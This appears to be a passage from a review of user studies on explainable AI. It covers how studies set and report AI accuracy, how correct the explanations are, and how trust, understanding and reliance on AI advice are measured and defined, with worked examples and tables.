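A reviewer who knows AI accuracy can often recover a and b even if the paper doesn't report them. All that is needed is the final accuracy and the agreement rate, which is how often people's final answers match the AI's. On a two-answer task,

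a = (final accuracy + agreement − (1 − p)) / 2p

In the top row of the table, people without explanations agree with the AI on 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 87% of cases. The formula gives a = (0.85 + 0.87 − 0.10) / 1.8 = 0.90, matching the 0.90 used above. Accepted correct advice accounts for 0.81 of the 0.87, so the other 0.06 is accepted wrong advice, and b is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. Without p, many combinations of a and b would fit the same two published percentages.

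These rates can be used to estimate roughly what would have happened with a better or worse AI, but they may themselves depend on the AI's accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a study of how the AI's stated confidence affects people's own confidence, warns that participants may disregard an AI that seems worse than they are. It also notes that a less accurate AI leads to more mistakes, and that feedback about those mistakes can reduce people's confidence in themselves. If people in the example became more wary of the 60% AI and accepted 80% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice, they would score 72% without explanations instead of 70%.

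Evidence suggests that the effect of explanations depends on whether the AI is right. Müller distinguishes tasks about the image, such as naming a bird, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer. Heatmaps usually helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was correct, and with tasks about the AI only when it was wrong. A more accurate AI would therefore tend to make heatmaps look better in a study where people name birds and worse in one where they predict the AI's answer.

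### How researchers choose the accuracy

Researchers often set the AI's accuracy themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants watched an animation of coloured dots and judged which colour was more common, then received an AI's answer and confidence. The researchers set four of the AI's five versions to 66% accuracy, which they considered high enough to be useful but not so high that people would follow the AI uncritically. They set the fifth to 55%, within the usual accuracy range of people working alone, to test whether a less accurate AI could still help if its confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

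In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical professionals made decisions about simulated trauma patients, and some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 75% because earlier studies had used that level.

These are sensible reasons for a single experiment. But with the acceptance rates from the example above, explanations would lower final accuracy by 1.75 points if the AI were 55% accurate, make almost no difference at 66% and raise it by 1.25 points at 75%. Such studies could disagree solely because each team chose a different AI accuracy.

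Using the same AI accuracy as an earlier study makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show what happens at other levels. Testing two levels in one experiment would be more informative, since the participants, task and explanations would stay the same. Researchers varied AI accuracy in 9 of the 68 studies Müller reviewed (13%). Lai and colleagues cite eight papers in which researchers varied the model's quality in some way.

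### What reviews record about accuracy

None of these reviews gives a count of how many user studies state the accuracy of their AI. Most record other things about it:

| Review | What it records about the AI | Is AI accuracy recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Model type, form of prediction, explanation | Only whether researchers varied it or showed it to participants |
| Rong and colleagues | Model type, explanation | Not in the main summary tables |
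| *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* | Type of AI, its output, how researchers presented it | No |
| *How explainable AI affects human performance* | 70 details of each study, including model and technique | Yes: model performance and share of wrong trials |
| Reinhard and colleagues | System type, explanation type and format | Discussed as a setting that some researchers vary |

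*Theorizing Explanations* (Herz and Klesel, 2026) reviews 44 information-systems studies, covering whether the explanations were local or global, what the researchers measured and which theories they used. The features listed in its abstract don't include AI accuracy.

Müller's review shows that recording the AI's accuracy in each study is feasible. The full coding table is public, so someone could use it to count how many of the 68 heatmap studies report the share of trials in which the AI was wrong. However, Müller excluded simulated AI, so the table can't show how often researchers report the accuracy of scripted systems. Researchers who script the AI's answers should find its accuracy easy to report, because they decide which answers will be wrong.

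The omission elsewhere is understandable, because Lai and colleagues wanted to map the design choices in a new field, and Reinhard and colleagues wanted to trace how explanations change people's perceptions and then their behaviour. But Reinhard and colleagues also report that explanations added nothing, or even reduced trust, especially when AI accuracy was low or medium. Readers would need the AI's accuracy in each of the 107 experiments to check how general that pattern is.

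### What participants are told and what they see

Even when a paper reports the AI's accuracy, that figure may not describe the advice that participants received. It usually comes from testing the model on a large set of cases that it didn't see in training, while participants see only a few.

If a model is right 80% of the time and researchers draw 20 cases at random, it will be right on exactly 16 of them in only about 22% of draws. Anything from 13 to 19, or 65% to 95%, would be unsurprising. Researchers can avoid this by selecting cases to match the stated figure, but an exact match may be impossible when there are few cases. In the trauma study, each person saw six cases with recommendations, and 75% of six is 4.5, so nobody could have seen recommendations that were exactly 75% correct.

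Researchers also differ in what they tell participants about the AI's accuracy. In the trauma study, they said that the AI could occasionally make mistakes but didn't say how accurate it was, to avoid biasing people. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and asked whether they considered that low, average or high. Lai and colleagues cite only five papers in which participants saw the model's accuracy, and only one, by Yin and colleagues, that they say studied the gap between the accuracy people are told and the accuracy they experience. No review counts how often the stated and experienced accuracy match.

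People form expectations about an AI's accuracy even when they aren't told what it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, some participants used an AI without being told how accurate it was. Those with a low- or medium-quality AI expected it to be significantly more accurate than it was, while those with a high-quality AI had expectations that were about right. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about expectations before showing any of the AI's guesses and paid people according to their answers.

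Expectations like these could affect a study of explanations. If participants start out overrating a poor AI, explanations that reveal its weaknesses can help more than they would if the researchers had disclosed its accuracy at the start. A review should therefore record the AI's accuracy on the cases participants saw and what the researchers told them about it.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

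An AI can give a wrong answer with a correct explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects a reliable customer's loan application because of a missed payment that was really a clerical error. An explanation that cites the missed payment is correct because it gives the model's actual reason, and it could help a loan officer spot the mistake. If the explanation cited the customer's debt instead, it would be incorrect, and the officer might never check the payment record.

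*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the forward-simulation experiment with time-series plots, kept the AI right on every case and varied only the explanation, which was a heatmap. Each plot was a wavy line with a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added at a random place. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap marked the place without revealing the class.

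The researchers then made some heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlight sideways until it overlapped only 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch. They randomly assigned 200 online participants to the four levels of correctness. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Explanation correctness | Participants | AI outputs predicted correctly | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
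| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People did clearly worse when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They interpret these results as a sign of a threshold between 70% and 100%. But people at the 70% level were already close to guessing, so their scores could hardly have fallen by another ten points. The lack of a further drop is therefore weak evidence for a threshold.

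Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others were near chance. At the two lowest levels, nobody got above 75%. Only 12 of those 23 successful participants could describe the pattern the AI used. Some of the others may have learned to read the curve without being able to put the rule into words.

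Participants' impressions were a poor guide to their performance. At 100% correctness, 59% said they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% at the 70% level and 37% at the 55% level, where most people were close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with performance when the explanations were fully correct, but otherwise there was mostly little or no correlation.

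This is good evidence that errors in an explanation can matter even when the AI makes none. It is less clear how far this applies to existing explanation methods, because nobody knows where they would fall on this scale, and their errors may look nothing like a highlight shifted sideways. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them.

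The researchers suggest that future studies vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. This could show whether people are less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation is correct, and more likely to when the explanation is incorrect but plausible. A scripted AI would work for this only if it followed a rule chosen in advance, as it did in this study, because otherwise it would have no reasoning for an explanation to get right or wrong.

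## What is measured besides reliance

In the experiment with shifted heatmaps, many people who could barely beat guessing still said they understood how the AI worked, so ratings alone would have been misleading. Apart from reliance, researchers mostly measure understanding, trust, usability and decision performance. For each of these they can ask people for an opinion, or they can test or observe them. These examples come from studies that Rong and colleagues and Lai and colleagues reviewed:

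| Outcome | Asking people | Testing or observing them |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Rate the statement "I understand this decision algorithm" | Have them predict the AI's output, or pick the inputs it used |
| Trust | Rate the statement "I trust the system's recommendation" | See whether they use the model when they could work without it |
| Usability and satisfaction | Rate satisfaction with the explanation, or mental effort | Time how long they read an explanation in order to memorise it |
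| Decision performance | Estimate their own accuracy | Count their correct decisions |

Kim, Maathuis and Sent, in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, found 77 user studies in the 73 papers they reviewed. Of these studies, 46 measured trust in the AI, 31 understanding of the AI, 22 satisfaction with the explanation and 20 performance on the task. They point out that their search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which favoured the first two measures. Lai and colleagues, who looked for studies of decisions, cite 27 papers that measured decision accuracy and only 15 that asked people directly about trust.

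### Felt and tested understanding

People's ratings of their own understanding often disagree with their test results. This may be partly because the two measures cover different things. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad (2023) showed participants a patient's details and had them pick the features they thought had influenced an AI's prediction of heart disease. Participants picked again after seeing an explanation, and also rated the statement "I understand how the model would behave for another patient". Someone could pick the right features from the explanation without knowing how the model would behave for another patient.

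Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. In one study they describe, experts found the charts easy to read but still couldn't tell how the model reached its predictions.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this bias in people without technical training. According to Rong and colleagues, the participants consistently rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it. A questionnaire about understanding will therefore tend to produce higher ratings if participants answer it before they apply what they have understood.

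Rong and colleagues' summary of studies comparing explanations with no explanation shows a similar gap. Felt understanding improved in 8 of the 11 papers that measured it. Tested understanding was also measured in 11 papers, and it clearly improved in four, while results were mixed in four and showed no improvement in three. The two groups contain mostly different papers, so this is only suggestive. Papers that measured both would allow a better comparison, but only 9 of the 38 papers on understanding a model in Rong and colleagues' full list did so.

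A newer experiment shows how far ratings and test scores can diverge. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people at what age hypothetical Americans should start claiming their state pension to get the most money in total. Everyone did ten practice scenarios and saw the best answer after each. A third also got a useful explanation, a third got a placebo explanation with no new information, and a third got none. Everyone then completed ten test scenarios without help, which contained 18 choices. The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter of its maximum for every year of error.

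Participants rated the useful and placebo explanations as equally satisfying, but those who saw the useful ones made significantly smaller errors in the test (p = 0.0025). With 63 people per group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Even so, someone choosing by satisfaction ratings alone would have had little reason to prefer the useful explanations.

Compared with no explanation, useful explanations significantly raised the bonuses (p = 0.036) but did not significantly reduce the average error (p = 0.073). Both measures are based on the same answers, but errors of four and eight years both earned no bonus, so large mistakes affected the average error more than the bonus.

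The choice of test can also affect the result. Rong and colleagues cite a study that found no differences between explanations using forward simulation, but did find differences when people edited the input to change the model's output.

Healthcare studies mostly measure understanding by self-report. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 33 papers that evaluated understanding, and 17 of them relied only on participants' own reports. Just two used a questionnaire to test what people knew about the model.

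### Trust as an attitude

Rong and colleagues identify five papers that measured trust by having people rate a single statement. They advise against this because trust has several parts. One questionnaire, which McKnight and colleagues originally developed for trust in online shops, separates beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity. If an explanation showed a loan applicant that the bank's AI is very competent but serves the bank's interests, the applicant's belief in its competence could rise while belief in its benevolence fell, and a single rating might not change. However, researchers can repeat a single statement after every case without exhausting people.

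Researchers also infer trust from behaviour, such as choosing to use a model or agreeing with its advice. Lai and colleagues warn that workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect this behaviour. For example, someone in a hurry may use an AI they distrust.

### Usability, satisfaction and performance

Usability covers how easy, helpful and tiring a system is to use. NASA-TLX is the best-known workload questionnaire, but only 5 of the 20 healthcare papers that evaluated mental effort used it, while 9 used questionnaires tailored to the study.

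Satisfaction is hard to separate from how well people think they understand the AI. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, has items on whether the explanation is satisfying, sufficient and useful, but also on whether people understand the system. A high score could therefore mean that people liked the explanation, thought they understood the AI, or both.

Behavioural measures of usability can also be ambiguous. Lai and colleagues cite 17 papers that used time on the task to measure efficiency, so less time was better. Another paper treated time spent with the AI system as a sign of interest and satisfaction, so more was better.

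Decision performance is easier to interpret when the correct answers are known. All 23 healthcare papers that measured it checked participants' answers against the correct ones. Some researchers use other scores, such as the share of chess games won or the time taken to finish a task. Self-ratings are less common. In Lai and colleagues' review, three papers asked people how accurate they thought they had been.

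One team combined the two approaches to measure how sound people's ideas about an AI were:

soundness = Σᵢ correctnessᵢ × confidenceᵢ

where i runs over the questions. Suppose that a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1, and people rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Someone who is wrong and certain gets −7 for that question, while someone who is wrong but unsure gets −1. An ordinary test would give both of them zero.

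### Questionnaires that nobody else uses

Only 19 of the 73 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed used an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire or scale, that another paper in their sample also used. Some of the other 54 may have used an established questionnaire that appeared only once in the sample, and some of the 19 changed the questionnaire they used. Four studies used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and none reported using it in its original form. Two kept eight of the nine items and changed the 3-point rating to a 5-point one, another kept five items with a 7-point rating, and the fourth didn't report which items it used.

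Lai and colleagues found that researchers often write their own questionnaires, and that many don't publish them. If a paper reports that explanations raised trust from 4.1 to 4.6 but leaves out the questions, readers can't tell whether participants thought the AI was more accurate, more honest or more pleasant to use.

Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and counted how many questionnaires were validated, meaning that someone had checked whether they measure what they are supposed to:

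| Outcome | Questionnaires | At least partly validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 28 | 4 |
| Understandability of the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Transparency of the system | 7 | 0 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |

None of the transparency questionnaires was validated, and few of those about the explanations were, even though explanations distinguish these systems from other AI. Only 26 of the 65 papers measured the usefulness of the explanation or people's satisfaction with it.

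Published scales aren't always rigorous either. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the developers of the System Causability Scale, a short questionnaire on explanation quality, modelled it on a "quick and dirty" usability scale and put brevity ahead of validity. The newer scale is narrower and measures how well people understand each input feature. Researchers can use it before they design an explanation, for example to find out whether loan applicants know what a debt-to-income ratio is.

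### The same measure in four schemes

Reviewers also disagree about how to group these measures. Rong and colleagues use four categories: trust, understanding, usability and human-AI collaboration performance. Kim and colleagues divide 30 measured properties into three groups. Eleven concern the quality of the explanation as users experience it, 17 concern its contribution to people's interaction with the AI, and two concern its contribution to performance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' groups include people's perceptions of the system, their experience of using it and their interaction with it. Mangold and colleagues sort measures of the system into affection, cognition, usability and interpretability, and treat measures of the explanation and of the user separately.

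Here is where three common measures end up:

| Review | Share of decisions that match the AI's advice | Rating of satisfaction with the explanation | Share of decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Trust | Usability | Collaboration performance |
| Kim and colleagues | Interaction | Explanation quality | Performance |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Perceptions of the system | User experience | Interaction |
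| Mangold and colleagues | Affection | Explanation | User behaviour |

Researchers define "interaction" differently. Kim and colleagues use it for people's experience of working with the AI and treat performance separately, while Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues include performance in it. Agreement with advice is a behavior, but it falls under perceptions in one scheme and feelings in another.

How a review classifies measures affects its counts. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give the number of papers on trust as 31 in one place and 30 in another, but list 29. They classify changes of mind and agreement with the AI as "explanation power", an explanation's capacity to make people accept a prediction. Ten papers measured this through behaviour or changes in perception, and seven of them are not among the 29. Lai and colleagues group switching and agreement with trust and reliance, so under their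 scheme the total could rise from 29 to 36.

### One standard set or a choice by purpose

Kim and colleagues use a hypothetical example to argue for standard measures. Two teams test the same kind of explanation, and one finds that it increases trust while the other finds no effect. If they used different questionnaires, nobody can tell whether the results differ because of the wording or because of the users and the task. A shared questionnaire would rule out the wording, so the teams could look for the cause in the users and the task.

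Kim and colleagues describe interviews that support choosing measures by purpose. Credit approval staff and insurance fraud investigators both had AI systems that listed the most important factors behind a score. The fraud investigators found this insufficient because they needed to combine the factors into a plausible story of how the fraud happened. The credit staff didn't mention this need. It would therefore be essential to ask fraud investigators whether an explanation forms a coherent story, but asking credit staff the same question would probably waste time.

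Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a 20-question survey is too long for a busy professional who has five minutes. They recommend choosing which properties to measure based on the users, the task and the AI's purpose, then dropping the less important ones. They also consider current standard questionnaires inconvenient because they cover several properties but give a single score. Some researchers report the answers question by question instead.

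Most of these arguments for variety are about which outcomes to measure, while the case for standards is strongest for how to measure each one. Researchers could have both variety and standards if each outcome had a short, validated questionnaire, and they chose the ones that suited their study and used them without changing the wording or rating scale. Lai and colleagues recommend something close to this, with researchers choosing measures based on their research questions while the field works towards common ones. Somebody would first have to split the existing questionnaires into parts and validate each part, since a questionnaire that is valid as a whole may not be valid when cut to three items.

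Tests of understanding are harder to share between studies, because a question about a heart disease model makes no sense for a loan model. Researchers could still agree on the procedure, such as whether the explanation stays on the screen during the test and whether people rate their understanding before or after the test.

The explanations in the pension experiment were supposed to teach people something, so the study needed to test what they had learned. Measuring only satisfaction would not have been enough, even with a standard questionnaire. Similarly, a study of explanations meant to improve loan decisions needs to test whether the decisions get better.

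## How reliance is defined and measured

Many user studies also record reliance, meaning how far people's decisions follow the AI's advice, but researchers have no agreed way to calculate it. If two teams analysed the same answers using different published definitions, one could report that participants over-relied on the AI 60% of the time and the other 12.5%.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so people can rely on an AI they distrust. Researchers often confuse the two. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) collected definitions of "appropriate trust" from 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Some of these papers define it as a match between how good people think a system is and how good it is. Others define it by behaviour, for example as the share of tasks on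 which people used the model's prediction when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong.

Mehrotra and colleagues clarify the definitions by separating beliefs, intentions and actions. In their example, Mary doubts her new GPS but uses it on an unfamiliar route because it's better than nothing. The GPS turns out to be accurate, so her belief was wrong but her decision to use it was right. A researcher who asked Mary to rate her trust would conclude that she trusts the GPS too little, while one who watched her drive would conclude that she relied on it appropriately.

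Nearly 40% of the papers in their review measured appropriate trust through people's own reports, about 26% through behaviour and nearly 20% through both. The rest had no user study that measured it. Ratings are hard to compare with an AI's performance, since nobody knows which score out of seven is right for an AI that is 80% accurate. Some researchers therefore vary the AI's accuracy and check whether the ratings move with it, but ratings can move in the right direction and still be much too low. With behaviour, researchers can check each decision against the right answer, though they still have to decide what to count.

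### One hundred decisions

Suppose someone makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers. Each time, they give a first answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

- The AI is right on 70 cases. The person starts right on 40 of these and wrong on 30, and switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 30.
- The AI is wrong on the other 30 cases. The person starts right on 18 and wrong on 12, and switches to the AI's answer in 6 of the 18.

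In every other case, the participants keep their first answer. Their accuracy rises from 58% to 67%. They initially disagree with the AI in 30 + 18 = 48 cases, because on a task with two possible answers, a person and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice / all decisions | 73/100 = 73% |
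| Switch rate | Switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements | 21/48 = 44% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice | 18/30 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | Correct advice rejected / all correct advice | 15/70 = 21% |
| Relative AI reliance | Correct switches / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 15/30 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Correct refusals / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 12/18 = 67% |

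*A Survey of AI Reliance* covers 71 papers published up to the end of 2023, and 29 of them use the agreement rate, the most common measure. This rate is easy to calculate, but in 52 of the 73 matches in this example, the person had already given the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice. The switch rate leaves those matches out, but it counts the 15 switches that corrected a mistake the same way as the 6 that introduced one. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these two kinds of switch, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

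The last two measures use only some of the data. Relative self-reliance here depends on 18 decisions, so changing one decision would shift it by almost 6 percentage points. With a very accurate AI, there may be hardly any cases to count. *A Survey of AI Reliance* reports that some studies used advice that was always correct, which makes over-reliance impossible to measure.

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move:

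weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone values a house at $200,000, sees the AI's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $225,000, the weight of advice is $25,000/$100,000 = 0.25. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. On a two-answer task, these are the only possible values when the person and the AI disagree, so the average is the switch rate. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way or that one person in four adopted the advice and the others ignored it. The measure also doesn't capture whether the advice was worth following.

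Over-reliance causes the most confusion. It is 60% if you count all the wrong advice that matches the person's final answer, but 33% if you count only switches to wrong advice, as a share of the 18 cases where such a switch was possible. The figures differ because the second excludes the 12 cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. Including those cases makes sense if you want to know how many of the AI's errors end up in decisions, but not if you want to know how the AI affected people's judgement.

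Raees and Papangelis use both ideas in one paper. Their main text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. The formula in their appendix counts only changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 6/48, or 12.5%. The under-reliance rate also depends on which cases are included. It is 21% across all cases of correct advice, but 50% across the cases in which the person had a mistake to correct.

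### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis group their 22 studies by the view of appropriate reliance that each study's researchers adopted. Ten studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The table shows the label for each of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong answers under each view, with the number of cases from the example.

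| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
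| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

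In the traditional view, reliance is appropriate whenever the final answer is right, so appropriate reliance equals final accuracy, which is 67% in this example. Even someone who never looked at the AI would show 58% appropriate reliance, and would be counted as over-relying on 40% of the wrong advice because they made the same mistakes independently.

The appropriateness view avoids this by counting only cases where either the person or the AI is initially right, but not both. That excludes 52 of the 100 decisions here. Its supporters think nobody can tell whether the AI affected those decisions. But the AI might have changed a person's confidence, or kept someone from reconsidering a mistake by making the same one.

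The dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to capture whether a technology's influence on people does good or harm. It has a label for every sequence, but its term "over-reliance" covers any switch to the AI's answer, including switches that correct a mistake. Beneficial over-reliance in this view is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, so over-reliance figures from the two views are not directly comparable.

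All three columns code answers only as right or wrong, which can misclassify or omit cases when there are more than two options, as there were in ten of the 22 studies. Suppose a bird is a rook, the AI identifies it as a crow and the person first identifies it as a raven. If the person sticks with raven, they have rejected wrong advice, but the traditional column labels this over-reliance because the AI and the final answer are both wrong. If they switch to crow, they have followed wrong advice, but the appropriateness view doesn't count the case.

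Few studies report the measures readers need to translate between the views. Thirteen of the 22 report over-reliance and ten report relative AI reliance, but only two report both. Five of the 13 report over-reliance without under-reliance, which can make a bad intervention look good. If a warning message made the person in the example ignore the AI completely, over-reliance would fall from 60% to 40%, but under-reliance would rise from 21% to 43% and final accuracy would fall by nine points.

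### Asking for a first answer

Any measure based on switching requires an answer given before the person sees the advice. A sequential protocol collects this first answer, but a concurrent protocol doesn't, because it shows the advice along with the task. If the person in the example had worked concurrently and given the same final answers, the researcher could still calculate the agreement rate, the 60% and the 21%, but couldn't distinguish the 15 mistakes that the AI corrected from the 40 answers that were right from the start.

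Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, including two that used both. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, the split was almost even, at 36 papers to 35. The difference probably comes largely from how the reviews selected studies, since several popular measures of appropriate reliance require participants to give an answer before they see the AI's advice.

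Neither protocol measures reliance perfectly. With a concurrent protocol, researchers count people as relying on the AI even if they would have chosen its answer anyway. A sequential protocol misses people whose first answer matched the AI's but who would have switched if the AI's answer had been different.

Asking for a first answer can also change what people do. It makes them think about the case before the AI can bias them, which could reduce over-reliance. But it may also make them reluctant to give up their first opinion, which could increase under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think harder about advice, among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. Requiring a first answer does much the same thing, so a sequential study may partly create the behaviour it measures. Whether this is a problem depends on the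 workplace. *A Survey of AI Reliance* describes two-stage decisions as very unlikely in practice, but experts who normally study the raw data before consulting an AI already work roughly this way.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues compared two protocols in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Their 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, the advice appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them.

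By the researchers' main count, over-reliance occurred in 2.12% of decisions in the concurrent condition and 0.9% in the condition where participants answered before seeing any advice. But in a further 1.92% of decisions in the second condition, the participant's first answer matched a wrong prediction, so no advice appeared to prompt them to reconsider. Including these decisions raises the second condition's rate to 2.82%, which is higher than the concurrent condition's.

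The percentages look tiny because they are shares of all decisions, and the AI was seldom wrong. As shares of the AI's wrong predictions, they look like this:

| Condition | Final answer matches the wrong prediction | Of these, person had already given that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the photographs | 28% | Unknown |
| First answer, then advice if it disagrees | 38% | 26% |

On their own, people made the same mistake as the AI in 26% of these cases. Showing wrong advice immediately therefore seems to have added only about 3 percentage points, while showing it after a first answer added 12. On this reading, the protocol meant to reduce over-reliance increased it. The evidence is thin, since each participant faced only three wrong predictions per condition. The experiment also both asked for a first answer and hid advice that agreed with it, so it can't isolate the effect of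 the first answer. *A Survey of AI Reliance* calls for a comparison in which only the protocol varies.

Researchers can estimate the AI's influence without asking anyone to answer twice by comparing participants who see its advice with a group who don't. If 73% of answers match the AI's in the first group and 52% in the second, the advice has raised agreement by 21 percentage points. This comparison doesn't show which decisions changed, and any shifts away from the AI's answer offset shifts towards it.

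### From agreement to influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), make a similar subtraction using people's own first answers. Their influence index is

influence index = chance-adjusted agreement of final answers with the AI − chance-adjusted agreement of first answers with the AI

The adjustment removes the matches you would expect from guessing. If both answers in the example are equally common, chance agreement is 50%. Agreement of 52% then becomes (0.52 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.04, agreement of 73% becomes 0.46, and the index is 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42.

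They applied this to four medical studies. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, and in another, seven orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. The influence index was about zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. Agreement rates did not show this difference, since the doctors' final decisions matched the AI's advice 71% of the time in the MRI study and 72% in the X-ray study.

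Their other figures help explain the gap. The radiologists changed 6% of their decisions, but only about half of these changes were towards the AI's answer, so the changes cancelled out. An index of zero therefore doesn't mean that the AI affected nobody. The orthopaedic doctors changed 24% of their decisions, and 19% of all their decisions moved towards the AI's answer. The odds of a correct diagnosis doubled in the X-ray study and barely changed in the MRI study. The X-ray figures are imprecise because seven doctors and 12 images give at most 84 decisions.

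The index doesn't measure whether the influence was good, so Campagner and colleagues also define an appropriate reliance level. It counts the cases where the person was right to switch answers or right to refuse. When the first answer matched the advice and stayed the same, the case counts if the person became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. In the example, the level could be anywhere from 27% to 79%, depending on how the person's confidence changed in the 52 cases of initial agreement.

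Using confidence makes sense because a doctor who becomes less sure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test. But after another adjustment for chance, the X-ray study scores −0.22 for appropriate influence, which is worse than chance, even though the doctors made much better decisions with the AI. The adjustment assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, but it may often stay the same, and a doctor who starts at the top of the six-point scale can't go any higher. Such a doctor gets no credit for being right and staying right, which probably explains part of the negative score.

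### Whether one definition could serve every purpose

Two more hypothetical people give the same first answers as the person in the example and see the same advice. One always accepts it and the other never does.

| Measure | Person in the example | Always accepts | Never accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 73% | 100% | 52% |
| Over-reliance (all wrong advice accepted) | 60% | 100% | 40% |
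| Under-reliance (all correct advice rejected) | 21% | 0% | 43% |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 70% | 58% |

The person who accepts all the advice makes the most accurate decisions, and the one who ignores the AI has the least over-reliance. Only the person in the example can tell good advice from bad at all, switching in 50% of the cases where that would help and 33% of those where it would hurt. You need both relative measures to see this, because either one alone gives a perfect score to someone who accepts or ignores all the advice without thinking about it.

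Combining the two into one number brings the problem back. The person in the example comes first on a simple average, with 58% against 50% for each of the others. But five of the 22 studies report the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct answer, and on that measure the person who accepts everything comes first, with 63% against 56%. The average weights both skills equally, while the share gives more weight to accepting correct advice because this AI is usually right. With a less accurate AI, the order could reverse.

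The best measure depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI should care most about the quality of the final decisions. A regulator worried about a faulty AI would want to know how many of its errors end up in final decisions, including those that doctors would have made without it. Someone designing explanations needs to know whether people can tell correct advice from wrong advice, and a psychologist studying persuasion may not care whether the advice is correct. Zero over-reliance is not always a sensible target, since the best possible loan officer in the earlier example accepted some wrong advice.

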